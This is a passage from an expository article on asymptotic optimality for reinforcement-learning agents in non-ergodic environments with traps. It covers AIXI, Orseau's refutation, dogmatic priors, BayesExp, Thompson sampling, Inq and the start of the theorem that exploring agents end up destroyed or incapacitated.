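# Asymptotically optimal agents in non-ergodic environments: why learning to act optimally anywhere leads into traps

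## Background: learning in an unknown environment that may contain traps

Asymptotic optimality is a standard for agents that learn by trial and error. An agent meets it if, whatever environment it faces, its performance approaches the best it can still achieve. The standard belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to collect reward in an environment it does not know at the start. Most of the theory in that field covers environments in which an agent can recover from any mistake. A smaller body of work, much of it by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and his students and colleagues at the Australian National University, studies what an agent can achieve when the environment may be anything a computer program could simulate, including environments in which one wrong action spoils everything that follows. The agents in this work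 are idealised and mostly have unlimited computing power, so the only difficulties left are those of learning itself.

### The setting

At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move its motors, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward might come from a human supervisor. The history $h_{<t}$ is the full record of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$.

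A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ that the agent takes action $a_t$ after the history $h_{<t}$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of the next observation $o_t$ and reward $r_t$, given the history and the latest action. The agent does not know which environment is the true one, $\mu$.

Textbook reinforcement learning usually uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the latest observation, or "state", and the next action are enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next. In the general setting, these probabilities may depend on the whole history. Cohen, Catt and Hutter, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020, revised 2021), describe an environment that has no observations and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent correctly labels the number of the current time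 step "prime" or "composite". No finite set of states can represent this environment, but a short program can compute it. The class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments contains every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy.

The agent also cannot restart. An agent that loses an Atari game goes back to the starting screen, so it has little reason to explore carefully, as Leike points out. A robot that drives off a cliff doesn't get a second run in which to learn that cliffs are dangerous.

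The agent's aim is to collect reward over an infinite future, and a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. The theory therefore gives each time step a weight $\gamma_t \geq 0$ with a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ onwards. The value of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\, \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right],$$

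the expected discounted reward from that point on. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from the same history. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values between 0 and 1 at every step. Without it all values would shrink to zero as time passed, and any two policies would look equally good in the limit.

The weights also determine how far ahead the agent has to look. The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of steps $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon$, so rewards beyond it can change the value by at most $\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$, the horizon never changes, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is always 459 steps. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ it grows in proportion to the agent's age, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ an agent at step 1,000 must look 9,000 steps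 ahead. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow growing horizons partly because people also tend to become less short-sighted as they get older, and partly because whether an asymptotically optimal agent exists depends on how the horizon grows.

### Ergodic environments and traps

An environment is ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other with probability 1. An agent in such an environment can recover from any mistake, losing only time. A trap is a part of the environment with no way out, and an environment that contains one is non-ergodic. A region of permanent high reward also fits this definition, but the traps that cause trouble are those with low reward. Leike uses "ergodic" more strictly, for an MDP in which every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, and calls an MDP "weakly communicating" if some policy does. The weaker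 condition is enough for recovering from mistakes. Economists use "ergodic" for a different property, which *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy* (2020) defines as a process's average over time being equal to its average across many parallel copies.

Reinforcement learning theory relies on ergodicity because it makes exploration simple. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains that, under this assumption, an algorithm that simply favours rarely visited states will eventually learn about every state. But it also points out that most physical systems would break before this procedure got very far.

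The assumption also does work inside the mathematical guarantees, many of which bound an agent's regret. Regret is the expected reward an agent gives up over its first $m$ steps, compared with the policy that would have earned the most over those steps:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right].$$

If regret grows more slowly than $m$, the average loss per step goes to zero, and researchers call the problem learnable. Leike cites a well-known regret bound for an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions that is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to $dS\sqrt{Am}$. The diameter $d$ measures the expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Other guarantees assume that the agent is periodically reset, which also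 rules out permanent damage. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), every earlier guarantee of sublinear regret in MDPs relied on some restrictive assumption.

Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity is more dangerous than the usual simplifying assumptions in theory, which often do little harm. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise usually does only slightly worse when the noise isn't Gaussian, but an algorithm designed for ergodic environments isn't built to avoid catastrophe, so it may encounter one in a real environment.

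### Heaven or hell on the first action

A small example, which Hutter calls "HeavenHell" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), shows that regret bounds cannot hold in general. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and faces one of two possible environments. In environment $\mu_1$, whatever the agent does after the first step, it receives reward 1 at every step if its first action was 1 and reward 0 at every step if its first action was 0. Environment $\mu_0$ is the same with the two actions swapped.

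An agent that knew which environment it was in would collect $m$ units of reward in $m$ steps. An agent that does not know finds out only after its first action, when it can no longer change the outcome. Suppose it picks action 1 first with probability $p$. Its expected reward over $m$ steps is $pm$ in $\mu_1$ and $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_0$, so its regret is $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_1$ and $pm$ in $\mu_0$. The two regrets add up to $m$, so at least one of them is $m/2$ or more. Every policy therefore has regret that grows linearly with $m$ in at least one of the two environments.

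Adding a cautious third action, which gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the choice open for another step, does not help either. An agent that always takes it collects $m/2$ in both environments, so its regret is $m/2$ in each. If the agent instead waits for a while and then chooses one of the other two actions, it gains in one environment what it loses in the other, so the two regrets still add up to $m$. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes the general problem: an agent cannot ignore an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, or risk taking it, because it might lead to disaster.

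Both environments are trivially computable, so any class that contains all computable environments contains this pair, and no learner can guarantee sublinear regret across such a class. A prior that favors $\mu_1$ could decide the agent's choice, and the agent would do well if $\mu_1$ happened to be the true environment, but nothing guarantees that it is.

### Optimal from here on

Hutter responded by proposing to compare the agent with an informed one at each step, given the history the agent has actually produced. Under this measure, the wrong first action in HeavenHell counts as a single wrong decision, whereas under total reward it loses the agent $m$ units. He thought this fairer because nobody deserves much blame for one bad choice made with too little information.

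Lattimore and Hutter turned the idea into two definitions. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if, for every environment $\nu$ in the class,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \left[ V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1},$$

where the history comes from $\pi$ itself acting in $\nu$. Write $\delta_k$ for the same gap at step $k$. The policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap vanishes on average over time:

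$$\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \cdots + \delta_t}{t} \;\longrightarrow\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty, \text{ with probability 1}.$$

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper dealt with deterministic environments, where the probability clause is unnecessary; later work applies the definitions to random ones. The weak version allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a shrinking fraction of its life. Lattimore and Hutter concede that this version looks more arbitrary than the strong one. They introduced it because they believed an agent must keep making some serious errors to learn the true environment. They also proved in the same paper that no deterministic policy can satisfy the strong version under any computable discounting.

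A two-armed bandit, a problem with two actions whose payoffs never depend on the past, separates the two definitions. In the version that Cohen and colleagues use, action 1 pays 1 with probability 2/3 and action 0 pays 1 with probability 1/3; otherwise the reward is 0. The best policy always takes action 1 and has value 2/3. Take geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, and compare three agents that differ in how they go on testing the worse arm:

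- An agent that pulls the worse arm with probability 1/10 at every step, for ever, always falls short of the optimal value by 1/30. It fails both definitions.
- An agent that pulls the worse arm exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so ten times in the first thousand steps and twenty times in the first million. Its average gap goes to zero, which satisfies the weak definition here. The gap still jumps back to at least 1/30 at each of those steps, so the strong definition fails.
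- An agent that pulls the worse arm with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ satisfies both, because its probability of choosing the better arm tends to 1.

The definitions work as one would hope in the bandit, which has no traps. In HeavenHell, however, every policy counts as strongly asymptotically optimal, including one that deliberately chooses hell. If the agent takes the wrong first action, its value is 0 from the second step on. The optimal value is also 0, because the comparison starts from the current history and no policy can earn anything from there. The gap is therefore zero at every later step. Lattimore and Hutter call this a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent is acting optimally once it is in a trap.

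The concession is smaller when mistakes can be repaired. Suppose an agent follows even the worst policy for the first $t-1$ steps, then switches to the best one. Leike calls an environment recoverable if the difference between the value this agent can expect from step $t$ and the value it could have expected by following the best policy throughout shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. He proves that in a recoverable environment, under mild conditions on the discounting, an agent whose expected gap goes to zero also has sublinear regret, so doing well from the current position amounts to doing well overall. HeavenHell fails the condition as badly as possible, since the difference stays at 1 however large $t$ gets.

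In environments with traps, asymptotic optimality guarantees something about an agent's learning but very little about its survival. It has nonetheless remained in use for lack of an alternative. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), describe the weak version as the only non-trivial and non-subjective optimality criterion then known for general environments.

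### AIXI and Hutter's conjecture

Hutter hoped that AIXI, an agent he introduced in 2000, would meet the standard. AIXI is Bayesian, so it starts with a degree of belief in each possible environment and revises those beliefs as evidence comes in. Its starting beliefs form a universal prior, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines as an assignment of a positive weight $w_\nu$ to every environment in the class, with a total of at most 1. (This class is somewhat larger than $\mathcal{M}$ because it also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.) The usual choice is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The weighted sum of all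 the environments is the mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu$, and AIXI takes the action that maximises expected discounted reward under $\xi$, given the history so far. No program can compute AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical ideal.

Optimism about AIXI was reasonable because Hutter had shown that its predictions about the consequences of its own actions converge to the truth in any computable environment. But he also saw that an agent needs accurate predictions for the actions it does not take in order to choose well, and convergence on the path it follows does not guarantee them. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he nevertheless claimed that AIXI's share of suboptimal decisions would go to zero in every environment "of relevance", which allowed for a few strange exceptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents Hutter's conjecture as one about strong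 asymptotic optimality, but Lattimore and Hutter give the weaker form from his 2004 book, that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010.

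## 2010 to 2015: what no agent can achieve, and what a bad prior can do

In his refutation, Orseau showed that in some computable environments AIXI tries unfamiliar actions only finitely often, and can then miss a change that would have doubled its reward. The argument applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior and rules out both weak and strong asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assumed that Bayesian agents balance exploration against reward in a principled way.

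### How a Bayesian agent stops exploring

The version of the proof in Leike's thesis uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1/2. "Leave" sends the agent on a detour that gives no reward before returning it to where it started. An agent that leaves at step $t$ is away for $H_t(1/t)$ steps, which is long enough that rewards after the detour add at most $1/t$ to its value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the detour lasts 66 steps. The best policy is to stay at every step, and its value is 1/2.

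Suppose a Bayesian agent left infinitely often. At each departure its true value would be at most $1/t$, which shrinks to zero. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, so its estimate at these moments would have to shrink to zero too. But the agent started with some positive weight $w_\mu$ on the true environment, and this weight never falls below its starting point, because $\mu$ is deterministic and gives probability 1 to everything that happens. The agent therefore always sees a policy worth at least

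$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \;\geq\; w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\, V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\geq\; \frac{w_\mu}{2}$$

whenever it stands at the starting point. The two requirements contradict each other, so the agent leaves only finitely often.

After the agent's last departure, its observations cannot distinguish $\mu$ from an environment that has behaved identically so far but now gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that leaves. In that environment the agent keeps collecting 1/2 when it could get 1, so the gap stays at 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

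Cohen and colleagues give a smaller example that one can work through numerically. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment $\nu_i$, action 1 gives a reward of 0 before step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ onwards. In $\nu_\infty$, it always gives 0. The agent counts steps from 0, discounts with $\gamma = 0.9$, and starts with weight 1/2 on $\nu_\infty$ and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ on each $\nu_i$, so $\nu_0$ gets 1/4, $\nu_1$ gets 1/12, $\nu_2$ gets 1/24 and so on.

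An agent that never tests action 1 has an expected value of 0.5. An agent that tests it once, at step 0, finds with probability 1/4 that it pays, and then takes it for ever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0. Its expected value is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\,(0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.5875,$$

so a Bayesian agent must explore early in its life. Now suppose that it has tested action 1 at step 100 and received nothing. This rules out $\nu_0$ to $\nu_{100}$. What survives is $\nu_\infty$, with its original weight of 1/2, and all the later environments, with a combined weight of 1/204. After rescaling, the agent believes in $\nu_\infty$ with probability 102/103. Even if every other surviving environment paid out immediately, another test would be worth at most

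$$\tfrac{102}{103}\,(0.9 \times 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than the 0.5 it gets for not testing. Waiting does not help, because the agent learns nothing about action 1 while it takes action 0. The same bound rules out another test after a failure at any step from 8 onwards.

If the true environment is $\nu_{1000}$, an agent that stopped exploring after step 100 misses half the available reward from step 1,000 on. Stopping was still the right choice under its prior, which gave $\nu_{1000}$ a weight of about one in two million. But asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment in the class, however little weight the agent gave it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents the same behaviour as a natural feature of AIXI, which explores only where it expects to gain something, not for novelty's sake. Cohen and colleagues also call it reasonable to stop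 exploring when exploration is risky.

### Why no deterministic agent is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether another kind of agent could succeed where Bayesian agents fail. They proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. For the proof, they assume that some policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal and build an environment in which it fails.

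The proof starts with an environment $\mu$ in which the action "up" gives reward 1/2 and "down" gives reward 0. The best policy always plays up and has value 1/2. For each step $t$, define a run as the shortest sequence of steps starting at $t$ that contains more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each run is three steps long. If $\pi$ plays down throughout a run, its value at the start of that run is less than $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$. Strong optimality requires its value to approach 1/2, so $\pi$ can do this only finitely often. So after some step $T$, it never plays down for a whole run.

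The twin environment $\nu$ matches $\mu$, except that if an agent plays down for a whole run starting at step $T$ or later, down gives a better reward, 1, from the last step of that run onwards. A program can compute $\nu$ because $T$ is a fixed number that can be written into it, and the discounting is computable by assumption.

In $\nu$, the policy $\pi$ sees exactly what it would have seen in $\mu$. It therefore takes the same actions, never completes a run and never has a value above 1/2. From any step after $T$, a policy that always plays down loses the rewards of the run except the last one, which together carry at most a quarter of the weight, and then gets 1 for ever. Its value is at least 3/4, so

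$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \;\geq\; \tfrac34 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac14 \qquad \text{for every } t \geq T.$$

A strongly optimal agent would have to stop running long experiments to do well in $\mu$ but keep running them to do well in $\nu$.

As Leike stresses, the theorem covers only deterministic policies, and a simple calculation shows how the proof can fail for a random one. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent in $\mu$ plays down with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at each step $t$, independently of its earlier choices. This probability goes to zero, so the agent's expected future reward approaches 1/2, as strong optimality requires. But the probability of three downs in a row is roughly $1/t$, and these probabilities add up to infinity, so such runs keep occurring forever. The agent never reaches a step $T$ after which it stops experimenting, so the construction of the twin fails.

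### Computable agents and far-sighted agents

The theorem's other two parts show that even weak optimality, which allows the agent to keep making mistakes, is often impossible to achieve.

No computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal, whatever the discounting. If a program can compute $\pi$, another program can run it, work out its next action and give a reward of 1 for any other action. $\pi$ then receives nothing while another policy receives 1 at every step, so the gap is always 1. An incomputable policy avoids this problem because no program could compute the environment built to defeat it. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this environment is about as complicated as the agent itself, so the result matters mostly in an adversarial world. They add that the result is more worrying if the environment is itself a learning agent, since the two could then enter an arms race in complexity.

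The other obstacle is a horizon that grows too fast. Under the discounting $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, the weight remaining at step $t$ is $1/t$, and half of it falls between steps $t$ and $2t$. Suppose up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4, and an agent infinitely often plays down at every step from some $t$ to $2t$. Throughout the first half of each run, its value is at least 1/16 below the best possible. These steps make up a quarter of all steps up to $2t$, so the agent's average gap at that point is at least 1/64.

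A weakly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs at some point. Lattimore and Hutter build another twin, in which down gives reward 1 forever after a complete run from $t$ to $2t$. In this twin, always playing down is worth at least 5/8 from any late enough step. The agent gets at most 1/2, so its gap stays at least 1/8. The argument applies to every deterministic policy, including incomputable ones.

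An agent has to test an action over its whole horizon to find out what the action leads to. Here the horizon is a fixed multiple of the agent's age, so each test takes up a constant fraction of its life. Lattimore later proved a more general result, cited by Leike, that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

### An agent that is weakly optimal

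Under geometric discounting the horizon is fixed, and Lattimore and Hutter could construct a weakly optimal agent. Its model is the first environment consistent with the history so far in a list of all deterministic computable environments. The agent acts optimally for that model most of the time, but at each step $k$ it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/k$. During the burst, which lasts about $\log k$ steps, it chooses between its two actions by flipping a fair coin.

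The model eventually stops changing, because the agent moves down the list whenever an observation contradicts its current model, and no observation contradicts the true environment. Suppose the agent settles on a wrong model and the resulting policy keeps losing value on average. Then there are many moments at which following the best policy for the true environment for one horizon of $h$ steps would produce an observation that contradicts the model. With probability 1, infinitely many bursts begin at such moments. Once the bursts are longer than the horizon, each has the same positive probability, $2^{-(h+1)}$, of taking the actions the best policy would take. One of them eventually does, and the agent must then drop the model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

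Exploration also reduces average reward only slightly, because with natural logarithms the bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps. The bursts must grow longer because single random actions would miss rewards that require a long sequence of actions, as in the twin environments.

The theorem gives no bound on how long any of this takes. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and only one sequence of 23 actions would expose the agent's error. A long enough burst has about a one in 8.4 million chance of finding it. The expected number of bursts grows only with the logarithm of the agent's age, so it reaches 8.4 million after a number of steps with more than three million digits. Lattimore and Hutter remark that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour. Nobody could build the agent either, because no program can find the first consistent environment on the list.

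This agent can also fall into a trap and still be optimal under the theorem. It explores at step $k$ with probability $1/k$, so its first action is always random, and in HeavenHell it goes to hell half the time. Lattimore and Hutter note that the same problem affects well-known algorithms for finite Markov decision processes, whose guarantees limit the number of steps on which the agent acts badly.

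### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's theorem left open how badly a Bayesian agent might do, since an agent that stops exploring after long and varied experience could still perform well. At the Conference on Learning Theory in 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI does not explore at all under some universal priors.

Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and a small number $\varepsilon > 0$. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Now define an environment $\nu_\pi$ that produces the same observations and rewards as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays 0 for ever after the first departure. The dogmatic prior corresponds to the mixture

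$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This still counts as universal, because every environment with positive weight in $\xi$ keeps positive weight in $\xi'$.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components give every observation the same probability, so no observation shifts weight from one to the other. Their relative weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu_\pi$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. At each step the agent compares two options:

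- If it continues with $\pi$, it expects $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$, because both components agree about that policy.
- If it departs, it expects nothing from $\nu_\pi$ and at most 1 from $\xi$, which makes at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ in total. This is less than $\varepsilon$.

As long as $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$ stays above $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal action. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.02 from $\pi$ will not try anything else, even if another action would give a reward of 1 forever. The agent may predict the results of its own behaviour perfectly, but its mistaken belief concerns only actions it never takes, so it never sees evidence against that belief.

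Leike and Hutter apply the construction to simple tasks. In one, the agent must predict the next bit of a sequence and earns 1 for each correct answer. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI with the matching prior does the same, which is worse than random guessing. In a bandit problem, such a prior can keep the agent on any arm with a positive expected reward. The prediction example fails if the agent cares only about the next reward, because threats about later rewards then have no effect on it.

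The construction works for Bayesian agents in general, but Leike and Hutter single out one exception. A Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of ergodic Markov decision processes if its effective horizon grows without bound. Leike explains that exploring such an environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, which become a vanishing fraction of the horizon as it grows. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in this class. An ergodic environment contains no permanent hell, but if a stretch without reward outlasts the agent's horizon, the agent values it no more than a permanent hell.

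### What the prior does to measures of intelligence

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their dogmatic priors are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural prior would be. The usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ depend on program lengths, and so on the universal Turing machine (in effect, the programming language) that runs the programs. For plain prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters, because changing it changes program lengths by at most a constant, and the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence stays finite.

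AIXI has no such protection. The machine that defines the dogmatic prior needs only $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. One could allow only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, with few extra bits, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

If the agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, a badly chosen universal machine can even make every policy optimal. Leike and Hutter build an "indifference prior" by putting $m$ arbitrary bits in front of every program and using them as a one-time pad to scramble the agent's actions. Every string of bits is equally likely, so the agent expects the same observations and rewards whatever it does. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

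These constructions also undermine a proposed definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined the intelligence of a policy as its expected value across all environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\epsilon) = V^{\pi}_{\xi}(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for the empty history at the start. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, provided the measure and the agent use the same prior. If they differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. One can also keep AIXI as it is and rig the measure, by putting nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. And for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal prior gives it a nearly perfect score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.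 *From AGI to ASI* still describes AIXI as the upper bound on this measure, which is correct for any one fixed prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists both Orseau's result and the dogmatic prior among AIXI's known limits.

Another argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. This property does not depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it in the class of environments AIXI considers. Suppose a rival does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some shared history. A short program can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in that environment, so it does not dominate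 $\pi$.

That left only weak asymptotic optimality. Leike and Hutter traced AIXI's failure to discounting, which gives a Bayesian agent too little time to explore before it must start collecting reward, and suggested adding a drive to explore. But they doubted that weak optimality was a good goal. An agent can achieve it by steering into a trap where the best policy is simple and the rewards are very low. If it explores instead, as Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) does, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

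## 2013 to 2021: agents that explore enough, and the proof that exploring destroys or incapacitates them

BayesExp measures what it could learn in the same way as a knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter described in 2013. The knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and takes the actions that it expects to change its beliefs the most. Suppose it has seen a history $h$ and then observes a further stretch $h'$. Its information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones:

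$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh') \log \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

A Bayesian agent can calculate how much it expects an experiment to change its beliefs, but it can't predict the direction of the change. If it could, it would have changed them already. When two environments remain possible and one experiment would decide between them, the expected information gain is 1 bit if they are equally likely and 0.08 bits if the agent is 99% sure of one. The calculation doesn't account for danger, so an experiment that might wreck the agent still counts as informative.

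### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

BayesExp collects reward according to its current beliefs until it expects some exploration plan to yield more information than a threshold. It then follows that plan for a burst of steps. Over time the threshold falls and the bursts get longer, but they also become rarer, because an agent cannot expect to gain more information over its life than the entropy of its prior, which measures its initial uncertainty. With an entropy of 10 bits, it can expect at most 100 separate experiments that each yield 0.1 bits. When BayesExp is not exploring, no plan would give it much information, so its predictions about every course of action must be roughly right, which makes it weakly optimal. It makes no random choices, so the 2011 theorem rules out strong optimality.

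Thompson sampling began in 1933 as a method for bandit problems. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and practicing the best policy. The agent also draws false environments that contain larger rewards, and it goes after those rewards and finds that they aren't there. If one of these environments has a large reward at the bottom of a ravine, the agent will eventually climb down to look for it.

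Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal in all computable environments. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls it optimal "in mean", that is, the expected gap goes to zero.

### Why exploring at random is not enough

A simpler agent would follow its beliefs most of the time and test something else with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. This works in the two-armed bandit, where every step offers the same chance to learn. In a general environment the chances can be much rarer. Suppose one action starts a long run of reward 1, but only if the agent takes it at step 2, 4, 8, 16 or another power of two. An agent that has not discovered this by step 1,000 will test the action at one of the remaining opportunities with a probability of at most

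$$\frac{1}{1024} + \frac{1}{2048} + \frac{1}{4096} + \cdots = \frac{1}{512}.$$

The best policy would profit at every one of those steps, so the agent keeps falling short of it and is not strongly optimal. Exploring more often helps only up to a point. If the agent explores at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it still makes fewer than four tests on average at these steps in its infinite life. Cohen and colleagues note that even if this probability declines more slowly, the agent can miss events that are rarer still.

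A constant rate of exploration avoids the problem, but the agent then keeps losing some reward to exploration forever. Kim and Lee (2026) accept this loss in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its future reward directly from its history, without a model of the environment, and acts at random at a fixed rate. They prove that its gap eventually stays below any tolerance $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance, provided the predictions it considers include the correct ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their theorem allows at most one random choice per thousand steps on average.

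### Inq

An agent can do better if it explores more when it has more left to learn. An action it has never been able to test is just as informative at step one million as at step ten. Cohen, Catt and Hutter used this idea in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) to build Inq ("Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner"), the first agent known to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

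Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for $m$ steps, including what to do after each possible observation, that has the highest expected information gain. At each step, Inq may start a new expedition or take the next action of one that began $k$ steps ago. It does so with probability

$$\rho(m,k) = \min\left\{ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \cdot (\text{expected information gain of the expedition}) \right\},$$

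where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring at or below 1. Otherwise, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. It never commits itself to finishing an expedition. For a three-step expedition the first term is 1/36, so the probability of choosing it three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656.

The proof relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain. Suppose $\rho$ stayed above some fixed $\delta$ infinitely often for expeditions of length $m$. Inq would complete each of them with probability at least $\delta^m$, and each would have an expected information gain of at least $\delta/\eta$. The total expected gain would be infinite, which is impossible if the prior has finite entropy. Cohen and colleagues ensure finite entropy with weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for a small positive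 $\varepsilon$. So the probability of exploring must go to zero, and so must the information that any plan could still provide. Inq's predictions then converge to the truth for every plan of a given length, including plans it does not follow, and the action it thinks best becomes nearly the best available. The theorem requires a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting.

Inq is consistent with the 2011 theorem, which covers only deterministic policies. A small probability of exploring reduces a randomized agent's value only slightly. This remains true in the middle of an expedition, because Inq decides again at every step whether to continue and will probably stop. If it had to finish each expedition it began, its value would drop sharply infinitely often, no matter how rare the expeditions became.

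Nobody can run Inq in full, because it is incomputable. Catt lists exactly how incomputable it is as an open question and suspects that it may be even less computable than AIXI.

### The destruction theorem

Cohen and Hutter posted the first version of the theorem in 2020. The 2021 version, written with Catt, added "or Incapacitated" to the title.

The theorem concerns any event $E$ that could happen in the course of an agent's life, such as its destruction. The event is accessible infinitely often if there are

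- a context, meaning a kind of situation that a program can recognise from the history, which occurs infinitely often;
- a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$, such that following $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from that context always causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

If a delivery robot crosses the same bridge every day, and driving at the railing for ten steps has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking it, then its destruction is accessible for as long as it keeps crossing. An event "becomes inaccessible" if it is accessible only finitely many times.

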